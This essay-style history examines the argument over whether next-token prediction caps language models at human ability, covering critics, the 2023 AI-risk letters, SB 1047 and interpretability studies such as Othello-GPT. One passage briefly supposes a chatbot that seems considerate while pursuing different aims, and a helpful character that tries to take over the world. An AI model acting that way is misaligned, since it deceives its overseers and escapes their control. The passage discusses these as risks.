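slope = *p* − 1

At *p* = 0.5 the slope is −0.5, at 0.9 it is −0.1, and it reaches zero only at *p* = 1. A negative slope means that raising the score lowers the loss. Suppose a paper reports that a drug worked, and the best human specialist, having read everything up to that sentence, would have given that result a probability of 0.7. If a model also gives it 0.7, the slope is −0.3, so training still pushes the score upward. The push weakens as the model improves, but the formula does not depend on how well the writer or the specialist would have done.

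The push does end when the rest of the text is random. If a page records fair coin tosses, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693 per toss, and one that gives 0.6 has an average loss of 0.714. In general,

average loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

Here P is the true probability distribution of the next token given the context, and Q is the model's. The entropy, H(P), is the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal reader who makes full use of the context. D(P‖Q) measures how far the model falls short of that reader, and is zero only when Q equals P. Training can reduce only D(P‖Q), which means moving the model's predictions toward the ideal reader's rather than any human's.

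### What the optimum doesn't show

One critic agreed with Yudkowsky that predicting text doesn't cap a model at human intelligence, but argued that we can infer very little about what a system will learn from what its loss function favours in principle. The reward for predicting winning lottery numbers is large, but nobody learns to do it. A network also has limited computing power, and training directs it to whatever lowers the loss most for the computation used. If lines like "2021 = 43 × 47" supply one token in a billion, learning to factorise lowers the average loss by less than three billionths. Guessing slightly better where commas go would lower it more.

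Another commenter illustrated this with a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in one sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet a program that trains on the game and wins a third of the time has learned nothing remarkable.

These objections show that a model won't necessarily become enormously capable just because its task has no upper limit. They don't show that its ability is capped at that of the people who wrote its training text. That claim needs a reason why learning would stop at their level in particular. A model may stop far below those writers on some tasks and surpass them on others, depending on its size, its data and how easily it can learn the skill.

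The critic also objected to Yudkowsky's statement that the task of a GPT model is "harder than being an actual human". The critic argued that human brains predict too, for instance the signals that arrive from the eyes. Predicting everything a person might observe is as open-ended as predicting the internet, since some physicists have had to make sense of the particle collisions that revealed the Higgs boson. On this view, Yudkowsky's statement doesn't make sense because it compares a task with a level of skill at some other task.

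Yudkowsky clarified in a comment that he was answering people who say that training on human text can't make a system smarter than the text. He agreed that the broader comparison, between the two tasks performed perfectly, would be false. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong called this a motte-and-bailey, meaning that Yudkowsky had claimed that a GPT's task is harder than a human's and, when challenged, retreated to the more modest claim that human ability isn't enough to do the GPT's task perfectly. The reviewer has a point about the wording, but the modest claim is enough to answer the people Yudkowsky was addressing. Another reviewer, who expects language models to be a dead end, still judged the post's point valid.

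Human error supports Yudkowsky's argument less well than he suggests, because some of it is noise. The critic divided errors into random and systematic ones. Predicting random errors is like predicting the lottery. Yudkowsky imagined a mind that hears someone invent the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa" and gives a 20% probability to "mongo" coming next. He didn't claim that GPT models were near this level, and the critic thought even a superintelligence would fall far short of it. The simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to copy the process that causes them. A network might learn only the schoolchild's faulty subtraction, and it would then resemble the child more than the actress.

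A third commenter proposed testing this by asking a model directly how a news story will turn out, then asking it to continue the reasoning of a person trying to work that out. If the second method gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying human steps of thought. The commenter agreed that a model would far surpass people in the limit, but expected AI to transform the world well before then, so experiments would have to settle the question.

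### Simulators

The pseudonymous writer janus had offered another picture of these models in the September 2022 essay *Simulators*. As Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten, early writers on the dangers of AI imagined three kinds of system: an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that carries out orders, and an oracle that answers questions. The GPT-3 of early 2022 was none of these, and asking it directly for a poem about trees could go badly wrong. To janus it was closer to the laws of physics. GPT determines how a text develops much as physics determines how a situation develops, with no stake in the outcome.

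The simulator is therefore different from the characters it produces. The same model can write as Darth Vader or as a friend who says she likes the user, and neither expresses an attitude of the model's own. In a story janus tells, a user asked GPT a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a smart one. The first time, GPT was continuing an ordinary text in which the question came up. This complicates tests like those of Marcus and Davis, because a foolish continuation may reflect the kind of text the prompt resembles as well as what the model has learned.

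Sutskever used a similar idea to argue that predictors could surpass people. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him on his podcast whether next-token prediction could only match human performance, Sutskever suggested asking a good enough model what a person of great insight and ability would do, even if no such person exists. Patel asked where the model would get that insight, and Sutskever answered that it would come from the data of regular people, since a model that has learned how characteristics produce behaviour can combine them in new ways. The story about the super-smart AI supports only part of this argument. It shows that GPT could already produce a better answer than its first one, which is a much smaller step than extrapolating to someone wiser than every author in the training text.

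Janus and Yudkowsky agree that predicting text can demand more than human ability. In *Simulators*, janus writes that a system which can predict everything is more formidable than any demonstrator it learned from. But Yudkowsky ends his post by denying that GPTs are simulators. He argues that someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip doesn't do it by becoming like a handaxe. Similarly, a system that works out who is writing and what they will say next may do most of its thinking outside the character it plays. The LessWrong reviewer objected that the post argues only about the training task, so it can't establish which description fits the trained model. That seems right, because two networks could make equally good predictions in different ways, and one would have to look inside them to see how each does it.

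### A chess model that beat its teachers

Chess makes the ceiling claim easier to test because ratings measure skill. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, drew on about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess. They trained three 50-million-parameter networks on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. An average player is rated around 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character of a written record of moves, without being given a board, rules or player ratings.

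Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three different levels. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, where the software almost always picks the likeliest continuation, the networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, better than any player they had learned from. The network limited to 1500 did not surpass all the players it had learned from.

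Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. Suppose in some position move A is good, and B and C are blunders. One player chooses A 40% of the time and B 60%, and another chooses A 40% of the time and C 60%. A network that has learned from both gives A a probability of 0.4, and B and C 0.3 each. If the software samples at those probabilities, it plays A 40% of the time, as each player does, but if it always picks the most likely move, it plays A every time, although neither player preferred A. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, compare this to a beginner in an auditorium full of 1000-rated players who call out their suggestions. If the beginner always plays the most popular suggestion, the blunders are outvoted because they are scattered across different moves.

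The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, a perfect predictor that samples at its learned probabilities never does better on average than the best of its sources. This result fits Yudkowsky's example of the actress, who also reproduces other people's blunders as often as they make them. It gives the ceiling claim little support, because a system's performance while imitating people is a poor guide to what it could do under another setting.

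The experiment doesn't show that the networks had the extra ability Yudkowsky describes, since a vote can remove only mistakes that most players don't share. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 network's failure to a lack of diversity in its data, and the two successful networks reached only the level of an average player. The Decoder interpreted the result as the removal of noise, with no evidence of new abstract thought. Chess also has a clear winner, and Zhang and Malach caution that their theory assumes a model meets situations like those it trained on, so extending it to reasoning would take more work. The result refutes the general claim that a model can't outperform the people whose records it learned to predict, but it provides little evidence about whether a text predictor could surpass the best scientists.

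### Why the warners drew the opposite moral

Many critics find it reassuring that a language model "only predicts human text", because this suggests a weaker copy of the people who wrote the text. Yudkowsky argues instead that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do, because they are solving a different problem. A system that learns to predict people will produce human-sounding text however it works inside, so the way it sounds is poor evidence of how it thinks. A chatbot could sound like a considerate assistant and have quite different aims.

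In his account of the simulator view, Alexander places the danger mainly in the character a model simulates. He sees little to fear from a pure simulator, because it has at most a weak goal of continuing the text. But developers train chatbots to play a single helpful character, and he worries that this character could behave like an agent and, for example, try to take over the world in order to help people more effectively. He also notes that future systems may differ too much from GPT for any of this to apply.

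Hinton told CBS News that because the systems understand, "we need to think hard about what's going to happen next". In a University of Edinburgh interview, he said he had begun to speak publicly because people were dismissing the existential threat as science fiction on the grounds that the models were "just stochastic parrots". He thought this was deeply wrong.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that nobody has given a reason to expect realistic networks to come close to perfect prediction, and that the powers of an imaginary perfect predictor don't tell us whether an achievable one is dangerous. The commenter added that even a very good predictor would have no reason to manipulate its readers, since text written to take over the world would be a bad prediction of what people write. Another commenter replied that this assumes the system ends up doing what its developers trained it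 to do, and that a system can be dangerous without being able to reverse a hash. The first commenter is right that the argument from prediction doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. AGI Friday uses the argument only to claim that there is no clear ceiling on how capable a language model could become. Its author puts the chance of disaster at 9%, which he considers high enough to make AI the most urgent problem humanity faces.

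## 2023 and 2024: the extinction letters, the charge of hype and the first disputes over policy

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months newspapers were printing the critics' arguments, and by the summer of 2023 people who wanted to influence the law were making those arguments to politicians.

Two essays from early 2023 reached the widest general audience. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) compared a language model to a photocopier that saves space by discarding detail. One such copier, at a German construction company, had labelled three rooms of different sizes as 14.13 square metres. Chiang thought that ChatGPT's false answers were likewise plausible filler for lost information, and that its rephrasing of the web gave an illusion of understanding. This is the understanding claim, with a mild form of the ceiling claim.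 He accepted that the tightest possible compression of a text might require understanding it, since the shortest way to store a million sums is to store the rules of arithmetic. That is close to Sutskever's argument about the detective novel, but Chiang pointed out that GPT-3 hadn't found those rules. It got only 10% of five-digit sums right, apparently because it didn't carry the one. He also said that his comparison would fail if models began to write text good enough to train new models. Later that year Microsoft researchers trained a small programming model partly on textbooks that GPT-3.5 had written, though most of its training text still came from people.

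In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull (2023) made the mechanism, understanding and ceiling claims together. They called ChatGPT "a kind of super-autocomplete" and argued that such programs can describe and predict but can't explain, because they have no idea of what could not be the case. They expected such a program to misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. They printed a long exchange with ChatGPT about the ethics of making Mars habitable, but didn't report testing it on the sentence about John.

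### The pause letter and the reply

The risk of extinction reached the front pages in March 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They wanted the labs to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. They also asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that other research could continue and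 that products already on sale could stay in use.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people signed the letter at first, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count later passed 31,000. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

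The letter's first footnote cites research to support its claim of "profound risks to society and humanity", and the first item is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Its authors objected within days in a reply published on the site of the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as marking machine-made text and images, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and listed worker exploitation, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to answer for what the models produce.

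The pause letter and the reply from Bender, Gebru and their co-authors have more in common than their tone suggests. The letter's signatories also wanted liability for harm and independent audits, and they raised propaganda and job losses. So they didn't ignore every harm already happening, although they said nothing about the people who label training data or the artists whose work went into it. The two sides disagreed more sharply over the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds". Bender, Gebru and their co-authors argued that such language puts the blame on the machine, when accountability belongs to its builders. They had turned the claim that language models don't understand into a claim about responsibility. But a person can hold a company fully responsible for a system and also think the system might escape the company's control, just as an owner is responsible for a dangerous dog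 that might get loose.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that gave "the risk of extinction from AI" the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others. The statement didn't commit its signatories to any action. Altman hadn't signed the pause letter, which would have required his company to stop work on its next model.

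### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. In *The postman always rings twice*, Horning explains that it describes critics who take the extravagant claims of developers and executives at face value and so end up promoting the technology they attack. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* applied the word to the pause letter, whose dramatic claims the Western press had largely repeated without checking. In *Ask Me Anything* (2026), Bareis identified four building blocks of the excitement over ChatGPT, one of which was praise for the technology as either an apocalypse or a quasi-religious calling.

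Vinsel's complaint covers progressive academics as well as people who fear extinction. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports that in 2024 he criticised these academics for deploring the harms of technology but then studying the latest fashionable invention instead of the things already hurting people.

The word "criti-hype" describes an effect, so it can apply to someone who is sincere. But it applies only if the developers' claims are extravagant, so calling a warning criti-hype assumes that the model is weaker than advertised and can't be used to show that it is.

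People who dismiss the warnings as hype make three further arguments, about advertising, distraction and the writing of rules. They often treat these as one argument, although different evidence bears on each.

### Whether warnings advertise the product

Bender wrote on Twitter that the pause letter's questions about nonhuman minds were hype that helped the builders of these systems sell them. Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, made the argument more generally in *Response to call for evidence* (2023), a submission to a House of Lords inquiry. He held that warning of existential risk is "itself a form of hype" because it sustains the belief that the systems are powerful. His example was Hinton, who had promoted AI as a substitute for radiologists and was now warning of harmful superintelligence.

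Many of the people warning about AI had no product to sell. Hinton had resigned from Google in May 2023, and Yudkowsky had been warning about AI since long before there was a chatbot to promote. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was pleased to find the philosopher David Chalmers, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, among the signatories. Bender and her co-authors had argued that academics in the field largely depend on Silicon Valley for money. That is a fair point about some computer science departments, but it doesn't explain why McKibben signed. Hinton wrongly predicted that AI would replace radiologists, and that mistake is a better reason to doubt his forecasts than any suspicion of salesmanship.

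The marketing argument is stronger against executives. Fortune's list of people who signed the pause letter includes the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Musk started his own AI company in 2023. His foundation was the Future of Life Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Margaret Mitchell's view that the letter promoted a narrative benefiting the institute's supporters. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* suggests that talk of Armageddon kept Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried in the press and made them look like visionaries, but it concedes that both might believe what they say.

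Knowing a speaker's motive helps us judge how much to trust them, but it reveals very little about the danger. It would be useful to know whether the warnings raised sales or share prices, but the critics who call them hype seldom offer evidence that they did.

The clearest overselling concerned what the products could do for customers. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, Molly White, a writer known for her criticism of cryptocurrency, describes a Microsoft Super Bowl advertisement in which someone asks the company's Copilot assistant to write the code for a 3D open-world game. When she made the same request, Copilot apologised that the task was too complex and offered a few lines to get her started. White still thinks the best a language model can offer is a mashup of other people's thinking. But she found the tools useful for proofreading and routine code, and she warns other critics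 that calling AI worthless loses them every reader who has found a use for it.

### Whether warnings distract from present harms

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that there is no reason to care about only one kind of risk, and that the editors had neglected an ordinary principle of risk management. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a reason to pay attention to unlikely catastrophes, but it doesn't address the complaint that attention is limited, and that attention to extinction leaves less for biased software and underpaid workers.

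Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

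Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the average change in each rating among people who had read the headlines about existential risk.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
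| AI could cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses. If the headlines distracted people, the last three rows should show falls. The only fall, −0.42 in May, narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger experiment in June didn't reproduce it. In February, reading about extinction also made people slightly more worried about AI's immediate harms. In every group, people considered the immediate harms more likely than the existential ones.

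The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't reduce readers' other worries about AI. They can't show what years of coverage do, and their rating scales don't make people choose between concerns, as a minister with one bill to introduce or a foundation with a fixed budget must. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how the warnings affect funding and regulators' attention.

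People with opposite aims have argued that the focus on extinction is a distraction. Bender and her co-authors wanted governments to regulate present harms more strictly. In Woollacott's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*, two analysts at a pro-innovation think tank complain that Britain concentrated on existential risk when it should have been speeding up the adoption of AI.

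### Whether warnings help incumbents write the rules

Regulatory capture is when an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Critics argued that talk of extinction could lead to this by justifying licences and safety tests that a giant company can afford and a small rival can't. Altman gave this argument some support two weeks before the extinction statement, when he told a United States Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis argued that the pause letter would instead have helped OpenAI's competitors, some of which employed signatories. A ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4, he wrote, would mainly have stopped OpenAI while the others caught up.

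Firms' private lobbying is better evidence of what they want than the public statements their leaders sign. In June 2023 *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials against treating general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk in the European Union's AI Act. McQuillan also cites lobbying over the Act, and thinks it shifted policy towards self-regulation. This is ordinary industry lobbying for lighter duties, and it doesn't depend on frightening anybody. OpenAI argued to the officials that its existing product was not especially dangerous.

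That record counts against the idea that OpenAI used fear to obtain heavy regulation, but it fits rather well with the suspicion that a company can warn about future systems while resisting rules for the ones it sells now.

### The House of Lords inquiry

In July 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began an inquiry into large language models and had to decide which of these arguments to believe. McQuillan's submission, dated 1 September, set out nearly all of the critique in a few pages. He wrote that language models are "optimised on plausibility not causality" and have no mechanism for checking facts. He was certain that they wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence, a system with cognitive abilities comparable to a person's. He also thought it quite possible that the bubble would burst within three years, but it hadn't burst by September 2026.

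McQuillan thought the models useless but expected businesses and public services to replace people with them anyway. His main fear was that the damage would be done by the time the failure became obvious. He borrowed the phrase "shock doctrine", Naomi Klein's term for using a crisis to push through changes without democratic debate. He argued that the promise of a transformed economy and the threat of extinction create the same urgency, which lets a few companies gain control. He accused the government, which was preparing an international summit on AI safety, of giving priority to "the fake dangers of rogue AGI".

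The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), described the technology much as McQuillan had. The peers wrote that language models are built around "probability and plausibility" rather than factual accuracy, and that this partly explains their invented answers. But they rejected McQuillan's claim that this mechanism limits how capable the models can become. They expected changes comparable to the invention of the internet and thought leaps in capability were possible within three years.

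The peers distinguished catastrophic risk from existential risk. They defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and tens of billions in financial damage. They judged one unlikely within three years but wouldn't rule it out, and they were troubled that nobody had agreed on warning signs. They asked for mandatory safety tests of the riskiest models and called it naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. They defined existential risk as a global threat to human life. On this they agreed with the critics, calling such concerns "exaggerated" and saying that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities.

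IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* quotes the peers' forecast that existential risks would almost certainly not appear within three years, and that it was "highly likely" they would not appear within ten. In ordinary English, "highly likely" leaves room for a chance of several per cent that they would, which is alarming for a threat to all human life under the principle in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. The peers probably didn't mean a chance that large, but they gave little reason to treat the remaining risk as negligible.

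The peers' findings give some support to the distraction argument at the level that Hoes and Gilardi couldn't test. They concluded that the government had "recently pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". They wanted more attention to near-term risks such as cybercrime, disinformation and discrimination, and to commercial opportunity, so they agreed in part with both Bender's side and the think tank. They also warned that the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing", and noted that companies that publish their models and companies that keep them private were each seeking rules that favoured them.

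### California's SB 1047

The House of Lords could only make recommendations, but in California the same arguments determined whether a bill became law. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who failed to comply.

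Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team and now invests in AI companies, told the *Financial Times* that the bill created liabilities for "science-fiction risks". LeCun blamed the bill on an illusion of existential risk spread by a handful of think tanks. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, made the distraction argument in a letter to Wiener, writing that the bill leaned heavily towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrated ones, such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes.

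The phrase "science fiction" fits a machine that decides to exterminate humanity better than it fits the bill's definition. A person with a model's help could cause every harm listed above, even if the model wanted and understood nothing. Critics could fairly say in 2024 that nobody had shown that a language model gave an attacker much help with such weapons, and the bill's safety tests were a way to collect evidence on that question.

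Wiener replied that the bill only required large developers to do the testing they had already publicly promised. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called it the bare minimum for effective regulation of the most powerful models. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies also signed a letter backing the bill, although their employers mostly didn't support it.

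OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although the capture argument implies that established firms would welcome it. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement fifteen months earlier, argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk, whose company would also have fallen under the bill, supported it. The $100 million threshold exempted small developers, so most of the burden would have fallen on the firms that critics suspected of wanting the bill. Several opponents also had money at stake, including Ng as an investor and LeCun as a Meta employee. Anyone who discounts the warners because of their interests has to discount these opponents too.

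The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he didn't call the bill's premises science fiction. He objected that it selected models by cost and size. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for not considering whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and for imposing strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large one. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems could do. A year later he signed a narrower law on the largest models.

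## 2022 to 2026: what researchers found inside the models

By the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, some researchers had spent nearly two years testing part of the critique by examining the numbers inside trained networks. Marcus and Davis had inferred from GPT-3's mistakes that it learned only correlations between words. Sutskever had argued that a network has to represent some of the process behind a text to predict it well. Researchers needed to look inside the models because a model's answers alone couldn't show who was right.

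### How to look for a model of the world

At each layer, a network turns every token in the context into a list of numbers, called activations. Suppose the text is a record of a board game. To test whether the network keeps track of the board, a researcher runs it on many games, records the activations, and trains a small program called a probe to predict what is on each square from them. If the probe does well on new games, the activations carry information about the board.

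The network might carry that information without using it, and a powerful probe might deduce the board by itself from traces of the moves. To check how much the probe contributes, researchers train the same kind of probe on a network whose parameters are still random. To test whether the network uses the information, they change its activations partway through the calculation, so that the probe reads a black disc where it had read a white one, and let the network finish. If the network relies on its record of the board, it should predict moves that suit the altered board. Its predictions should stay the same if it relies only on which moves usually follow which, because the text hasn't changed.

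### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which a list of moves doesn't include.

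The network, Othello-GPT, learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, and learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or a board, or told it that C4 is next to C5. On games it hadn't seen, the move it predicted as most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

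Memorization can't explain the first result. When Li and colleagues trained a model without any games that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

Their best probe misread 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network misread about 26%. For the intervention, they took 1,000 positions and changed one square in each. If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, for example, they compared those with the eight moves the network rated most likely, and counted both the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. The average was 2.68 errors per position without the intervention and 0.12 with it. They also altered another 1,000 positions into boards that legal play can never reach, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This second test is more telling because no training game could have contained those boards,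 so the network could not have copied its answers from one.

A linear probe, which only adds up activations with fixed weights and so can compute little by itself, got at least 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained this puzzling result. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for black and white was right about 75% of the time, while one for "mine" and "yours" was right up to 99.6% of the time. Nanda and colleagues could then change how the model represented a square by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which cut the average error from 2.72 to 0.10. When researchers fail to find a representation in a network, they may therefore have searched for it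 under the wrong description.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy, and represented it in similar ways.

### Othello as a collection of local rules

Some evidence from the same network supports the critics. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where researchers could correctly read off the whole board. As the board fills up, most of the remaining empty squares become legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough to identify them. The network's representation of the board still had some influence, because interventions on it late in the game worked almost as well as before.

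In 2024 several researchers tried to reverse-engineer the Othello network completely. Their best guess was that it works out the board from a "bag" of independent rules, each concerning a few squares. One rule is that if someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is often wrong, and rules in later layers correct it. The researchers also found 610 neurons that each detect particular arrangements of discs making one specific move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements, and neurons in three of the network's eight layers matched 75.2% of them almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because corners are rarely legal early in a game. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network had also learned one compact method.

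This is close to what a critic would expect. The rule of Othello can be stated in one sentence, but the network seems to have learned it separately for each part of the board. A person who knows the game could play on a 10×10 board straight away, but rules about particular squares, such as A4 and B4, would not help with that.

Commenters on the work replied that the network could hardly have worked any other way, because replaying a game exactly can take 60 steps in sequence and Othello-GPT has only eight layers. One added that an ordinary program for checking legal moves, once compiled, also runs as a long series of local checks. That explains why the network's method is messy, but it doesn't make the rules any more general. The local rules are also consistent with the interventions. The network works out the board with those rules, and the interventions show that it then uses the result.

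### Planning a rhyme

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. A chatbot's network is much larger, and no one knows beforehand which variables to probe for. In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of one of the company's commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of 30 million components called features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as the word "rabbit" or the idea of a capital city. They used the substitute to trace which features influenced which on a given prompt, then tested the resulting diagram by changing those features in the real model.

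In one simple case, Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with "capital" led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the sentence would not do this, but the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin alongside the two-step route.

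The best-known case is a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote that his hunger was like a starving rabbit. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, and expected it to improvise until the last word and then find one that rhymed. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the line ended in "habit". When they added features for "green" there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "green". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break produced a line ending in the chosen word 70% of the time, while adding them anywhere else had no effect. The planned ending also influenced earlier words in the line, such as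 "like", which prepares for the comparison with a rabbit.

This kind of planning is an unsurprising result of pretraining. Human poets often know their rhyme before they write the line, so the words in the middle of a line depend partly on the word at the end. A network that predicts the ending early will predict those middle words better. Planning is therefore one way to lower the loss on the next token, so a model that only predicts the next token can also plan ahead.

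Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, so they show that such mechanisms exist but not how common they are. Anthropic also sells the model it studied, which makes outside checks worthwhile. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and reports planning circuits similar to those in Haiku.

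### Adding 36 and 59

Ted Chiang had cited GPT-3's failures at addition as evidence against it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found two routes running in parallel. One estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other finds the exact last digit, 5, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Haiku has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as people do, but it doesn't combine the parts the way schools teach.

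The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. The feature helped the model predict that year, and when the researchers replaced it with a feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. The "6 plus 9" feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and the previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. It is much more general than Othello-GPT's rules about particular squares.

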